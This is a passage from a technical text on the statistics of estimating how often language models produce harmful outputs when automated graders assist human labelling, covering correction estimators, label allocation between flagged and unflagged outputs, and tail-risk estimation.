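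Even the best estimator saves a limited number of labels. With PPI++, a set of labels achieves the variance of a set at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large. Dorner and colleagues prove that this factor cannot exceed two when the grader is no more accurate at a task than the model it grades. In their experiments on the MMLU and MT-Bench benchmarks, savings above a factor of two were rare and appeared only when the strongest models graded much weaker ones. Their theorem compares accuracies on a task, so it does not apply directly to harm, but the formula does. For the HarmBench classifier, the factor is 3.1 at a true rate of 50%, 1.24 at 5% and 1.05 at 1%, so when harm is rare, thousands of extra verdicts add very little to a random sample of labels.

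### When correction beats human labels alone

An evaluator with a budget of n labels could also skip the grader and use the labelled average. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the smaller variance. They assume unlimited grading and a random sample of labels, with about n(1 − θ) harmless outputs and nθ harmful ones. Putting these numbers into the variance formula given earlier leaves

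[(1 − θ) f(1 − f) + θ s(1 − s)] / (nJ²)

If the grader has the same accuracy q on both categories, s(1 − s) and f(1 − f) both equal q(1 − q), and J = 2q − 1. The variance becomes q(1 − q)/(n(2q − 1)²). It is no larger than θ(1 − θ)/n when

θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

The left side is at most 1/4, which it reaches at θ = 50%. Solving for q shows that a grader less than 85.4% accurate loses to human labels at every true rate. As θ falls, the accuracy it needs rises:

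q ≥ ½ [1 + 1/√(1 + 4θ(1 − θ))]

This is 95.8% at a true rate of 5% and 99.0% at 1%.

When accuracy differs between the two categories, the condition is ρ² ≥ 1/2. The HarmBench classifier meets it for true rates from about 21% to 95%. Timm and colleagues' grader, which has far fewer false alarms but more misses, meets it from about 6% to 65%. In the running example at a true rate of 5%, the corrected estimate has about four times the variance of an estimate from labelling the same number of outputs directly.

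None of the seven current graders that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Both benchmarks test which answer people prefer, so these results provide little evidence about whether graders of harm would meet the condition.

At low true rates, the reason to use correction is therefore that the same labels can be reused across models. In the running example, one shared sample of about 2,050 labels gives each model's estimate the same variance as 500 new labels from that model would, so sharing saves labels from the fifth model onwards. This works only if the response matrix is stable across those models. An evaluator who already has random labels from the model under test has no reason to prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate, because PPI++ is at least as precise as either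 alternative in large samples.

### Labelling more of the flagged outputs

The limit on savings derived by Dorner and colleagues applies to labels drawn at random. An evaluator can do better by using the verdicts to decide what to label. People label separate random samples of flagged and unflagged outputs, as in the earlier method for estimating s and f. With n₊ and n₋ labels in the two groups, and harmful shares h₊ and h₋, the estimate of θ is

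θ̂ = p h₊ + (1 − p) h₋

where p is now the flagged share of all the outputs. When the evaluator has graded many more outputs than people have labelled, its variance is approximately

p² h₊(1 − h₊)/n₊ + (1 − p)² h₋(1 − h₋)/n₋

Neither formula uses a response matrix. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when each group gets labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation.

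For the HarmBench classifier at a true rate of 5%, about 24% of flagged outputs and 0.16% of unflagged outputs are harmful. The best split of 500 labels is 364 flagged and 136 unflagged outputs, which gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. A random sample of 500 would give 1.0 points, or 0.9 with PPI++. Without PPI++, a random sample would need about 1,700 labels to match the split's standard error. This ratio is about the same at a true rate of 1%, where PPI++ reduces the standard error by almost nothing.

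Sometimes it is better to label mostly unflagged outputs. Timm and colleagues' grader misses 23.6% of harmful outputs, so at the same true rate of harm, 1.3% of its unflagged outputs are harmful. The best split of 500 labels is then 108 flagged and 392 unflagged outputs.

### A few misses can dominate

The estimate of θ can depend on a few harmful outputs that the grader missed, as the weighted estimate of s did earlier. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, labels show that 40% of the flagged outputs are harmful, and people also label 500 unflagged outputs. Each of those 500 represents 198 unflagged outputs.

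| Harmful outputs found among 500 unflagged | Estimated harmful-output rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40% |
| 1 | 0.60% |
| 2 | 0.80% |
| 4 | 1.19% |

Two hard-to-judge labels can double the result, so a second annotator should check every miss. Even if the sample contains no misses, the 95% upper limit on h₋ is 0.6%, so the total rate could be as high as about 1.0%. Labelling more flagged outputs would not reduce this uncertainty.

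*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling for measuring how much illegal or abusive content a platform misses. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because people supply every label. The paper adds that groups with very low rates need few labels. That holds for small groups, but the unflagged group usually contains most of the outputs, so it can need many labels despite its low rate.

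If the grader gives scores, the evaluator can divide the unflagged outputs further by score and label more of those just below the threshold. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) extends this by giving every item its own probability of selection, which rises with a risk score, and weighting each label by the inverse of that probability. Items without a score are given a typical score so new content can still be selected. The same precaution would suit outputs on which a grader gives no verdict. According to the paper, making selection depend too strongly on the scores reduces the effective sample size, because a few labels get very large weights.

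Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much each use of the scores adds. They used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They hid the labels and revealed only those that each method selected, a quarter of the total in the main tests. After they divided outputs into ten groups by score and labelled each group in proportion to its size, even the best possible linear prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Grouping and correction use the same information. With a two-verdict grader, proportional labelling of flagged and unflagged outputs has the same variance as PPI++ in large samples.

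Giving some groups more labels than their size warranted had much larger effects. When the scores determined the split, the change in error for the 19 systems ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain about its top-scoring group, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to 5, but people found that only 77% of the answers in that group were supported. The same problem would arise in a safety test if the grader were confidently wrong about one kind of harmful output, because the rule would then hardly sample it.

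Liu and colleagues recommend proportional labelling as a starting point, but the outcomes they studied were mostly common. When harm is rare, most of the labels in a proportional sample go to outputs that are almost certainly harmless. A reasonable compromise is to label more of the flagged outputs but set a minimum number of labels for every group, however confident the grader is. An evaluator could also set these numbers after a small pilot. In the question-answering tests, however, pooling the pilot labels with later ones meant that nominal 95% intervals covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, so the analysis needs to handle the pilot labels carefully.

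When harmful outputs are very rare, even a large sample of unflagged outputs will probably contain none. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that harmful outputs are often rare for a model that seems safe, yet would still occur at the scale of real deployment. Its method changes how outputs are generated instead of which ones people label. It uses steering vectors, which alter the model's internal activations, to build an unsafe version of the model, then uses that version to estimate how likely the original is to produce harmful text. This requires access to the model's weights. A language model still labels which outputs are harmful, and the paper lists labelling mistakes as a source of error in the estimate.
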